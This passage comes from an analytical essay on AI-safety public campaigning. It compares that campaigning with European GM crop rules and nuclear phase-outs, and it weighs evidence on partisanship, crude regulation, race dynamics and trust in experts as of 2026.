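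**Genetically modified crops in Europe.** Modified soya reached Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people. Campaigners were speaking to a public that no longer trusted official reassurances about food. The EU approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and a World Trade Organization panel later ruled that the delay broke trade rules. European farmers still grow only one modified crop commercially, a type of maize, although EU-funded research found that modified crops were not inherently riskier than conventional ones.

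This case most supports those who fear public campaigning. Voters overcame a powerful industry, as Culpepper would expect, but the rules fitted the evidence badly. As with AI, a few large companies, many of them American, were selling a technology that people distrusted. But European shoppers gained little from modified soya and could easily do without it. More than a billion people use AI, so a similar freeze would meet far more resistance.

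American utilities began cancelling nuclear reactors in the mid-1970s because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 made this decline worse. The German government extended the lives of the country's reactors in 2010 but reversed the decision within months of the Fukushima disaster in 2011. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2019) estimated that replacing nuclear power largely with coal caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

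Nuclear power resembles frontier AI in that the worst accidents are rare, terrifying and hard to estimate. Its history suggests that a visible accident can change policy faster than decades of campaigning. The comparison is weaker for the downsides of restriction. Closing a reactor meant burning more coal, which caused harm that researchers could count, while delaying a frontier model mostly postpones benefits that are hard to predict.

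### Which fears have come true

Publicity has not made AI safety a partisan issue among voters so far, despite fears that it would. Majorities of both parties wanted more regulation in October 2026, two years after SB 1047 and a month after the surge began. Politicians could still divide voters, most likely over China. Pollsters could find out whether this happens by asking the same question every few months and publishing the results by party. A congressional vote on a strict safety bill would show whether politicians had divided before voters did.

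There is more reason to worry about crude or misdirected rules. The European freeze on modified crops shows that public pressure can produce them, and the data centre votes show public anger directed at something other than catastrophic risk. SB 53 is evidence against this worry, since it followed a very public fight and concentrates on catastrophic risk. The laws that states pass in 2027 will be a better test. If most of them restrict data centres and chatbots but ignore frontier models, Leicht's warning about other causes taking over will look right.

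There is little recent evidence for the fear that warnings encourage an AI race. OpenAI's founding remains the best example, and there is no comparable case from the public campaigns of 2024 to 2026. Private warnings can have the same effect. Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about a possible German atomic bomb helped start the American bomb programme. Internal records of why governments and investors began new AI projects could show whether warnings played a part, but they may stay secret for years.

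It is too early to say whether campaigns have made officials trust experts less. Voters still trusted independent experts six months after the petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's house, but Leicht was concerned about access to government. Researchers could compare how often officials met established safety groups before and after the attack, using the meeting records that some governments publish.

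Campaigners have good evidence that an expert who relies on favourable polls is likely to be disappointed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though a majority in the fairest poll supported it. Their other claim, that organised voters can win a strong law, remains unproven. The race in New York's 12th District was a poor test because both leading candidates supported AI safety. A better test would be a close race in which the candidates disagreed about a specific safety bill and voters said the bill had decided their choice.
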